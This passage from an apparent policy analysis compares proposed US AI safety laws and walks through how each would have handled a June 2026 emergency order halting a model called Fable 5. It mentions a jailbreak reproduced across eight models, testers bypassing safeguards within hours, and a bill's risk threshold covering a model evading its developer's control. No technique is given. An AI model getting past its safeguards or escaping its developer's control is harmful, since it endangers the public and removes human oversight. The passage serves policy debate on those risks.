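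The proposals also differ on whether the government should set a standard in advance. In a letter published by ARI (2026), consumer and AI safety groups told Senate leaders in September that binding standards written by government were a minimum requirement. The SAFE AI Act would meet that requirement, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not, and Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for a safe model. A fixed law protects companies from officials who change their minds, but it would quickly become outdated in this industry, for the reasons Wu gave.

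Small differences in wording could have decided the June dispute. Anthropic's main defence was that other AI models could do what Fable 5 had done. The July FRONTIER text excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival chatbot's answers don't count under that exception. Anthropic could still cite another clause, which covers help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". A court would have to decide whether help from a rival's model is publicly available.

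Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, so they could lawfully wait a month to report a danger they found on the first day of a month-long assessment.

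### How long an order lasts, and who reviews it

An emergency order needs an expiry date, because officials who can extend it by doing nothing have little reason to hurry. Lutnick's June order applied "until further notice". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and a "targeted emergency authority" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, but the statement gives no time limit. An expiry date would matter less under the MONITOR Act, which would keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it. The more important deadline would be the regulator's, because an unanswered application has the same effect as a ban.

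Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block anything, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft partly accounts for that harm, because the department can't win without proving a grave danger. But a judge could accept that the danger was real and still refuse the order because so many people used the model.

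Hashim argues that the draft would make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government that can't enforce rules against anyone. After 2026, both fears seem reasonable. Anthropic has said that it will change the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

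The government could issue an order immediately and seek a judge's approval soon afterward. American law already allows this for secret surveillance in national security cases. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. The judges can read classified evidence, so secrecy doesn't rule out review. Critics complain that this court usually hears only the government's side and rarely refuses a request. But an AI developer would know about the order against it and could send its own lawyers, with security clearances if necessary.

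### The June case under two of the designs

If Anthropic's draft had been law on 12 June and the case had followed ordinary court practice, the Commerce Department would have spent that Friday preparing a petition instead of a letter. A judge can grant a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Fable 5 might still have gone offline that night, but only until 26 June at the latest, barring an extension.

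A cautious judge would more likely have held a hearing early the next week. By then Anthropic could have shown that eight models reproduced the exploit, and Katie Moussouris could have given evidence. Based on what is now public, the government would probably have lost by about 16 June, and Fable 5 would have stayed available while Anthropic built its fix. But a China-linked group had reportedly already used the jailbreak. If officials had proof of that, the judge would have seen it and the government might have won.

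Under the SAFE AI Act, much of the argument would have taken place before the launch. Government evaluators would have tested Fable 5 against a written standard before anyone used it, even inside Anthropic. British testers partly bypassed the safeguards within hours, so evaluators with similar skills would probably have known about weaknesses like this by 9 June. They could have delayed the launch or decided that such weaknesses were acceptable.

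If they had accepted them and Amazon had still called, the Commerce Secretary could have halted the model on 12 June, and users would have lost it that evening, as they did. But government evaluators could have spent the weekend testing the jailbreak inside the company, and by Monday 15 June officials might have had their own evidence of how serious it was. How quickly the model came back would then have depended on the time limit. If officials had needed a judge's approval within seven days, as with emergency surveillance, they would have had to defend the order by 19 June, a week before Lutnick first relaxed the real one.

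This assumes the SAFE AI Act had been in force long enough. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the Act's biggest problem, because the emergency power would start almost immediately but most of the rest would take 18 months. For the whole system to work on 9 June 2026, Congress would have had to pass the Act by 9 December 2024. If Congress had passed it in January 2026, the Secretary would have had the power to halt Fable 5 but no evaluators inside Anthropic and no written standard. The order would have had firmer legal authority but otherwise looked much like the real one.

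Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, though Congress has passed no law requiring them to.

A new law would not necessarily replace the export power. In a statement from Rep. Lieu's office, the sponsors of another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, say that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. If Congress creates a careful procedure for stopping a model but leaves the export power as it is, a Commerce Secretary who wants to act quickly can still send a letter instead. To prevent that, the new law would have to make its own procedure the only way to withdraw a model from Americans.
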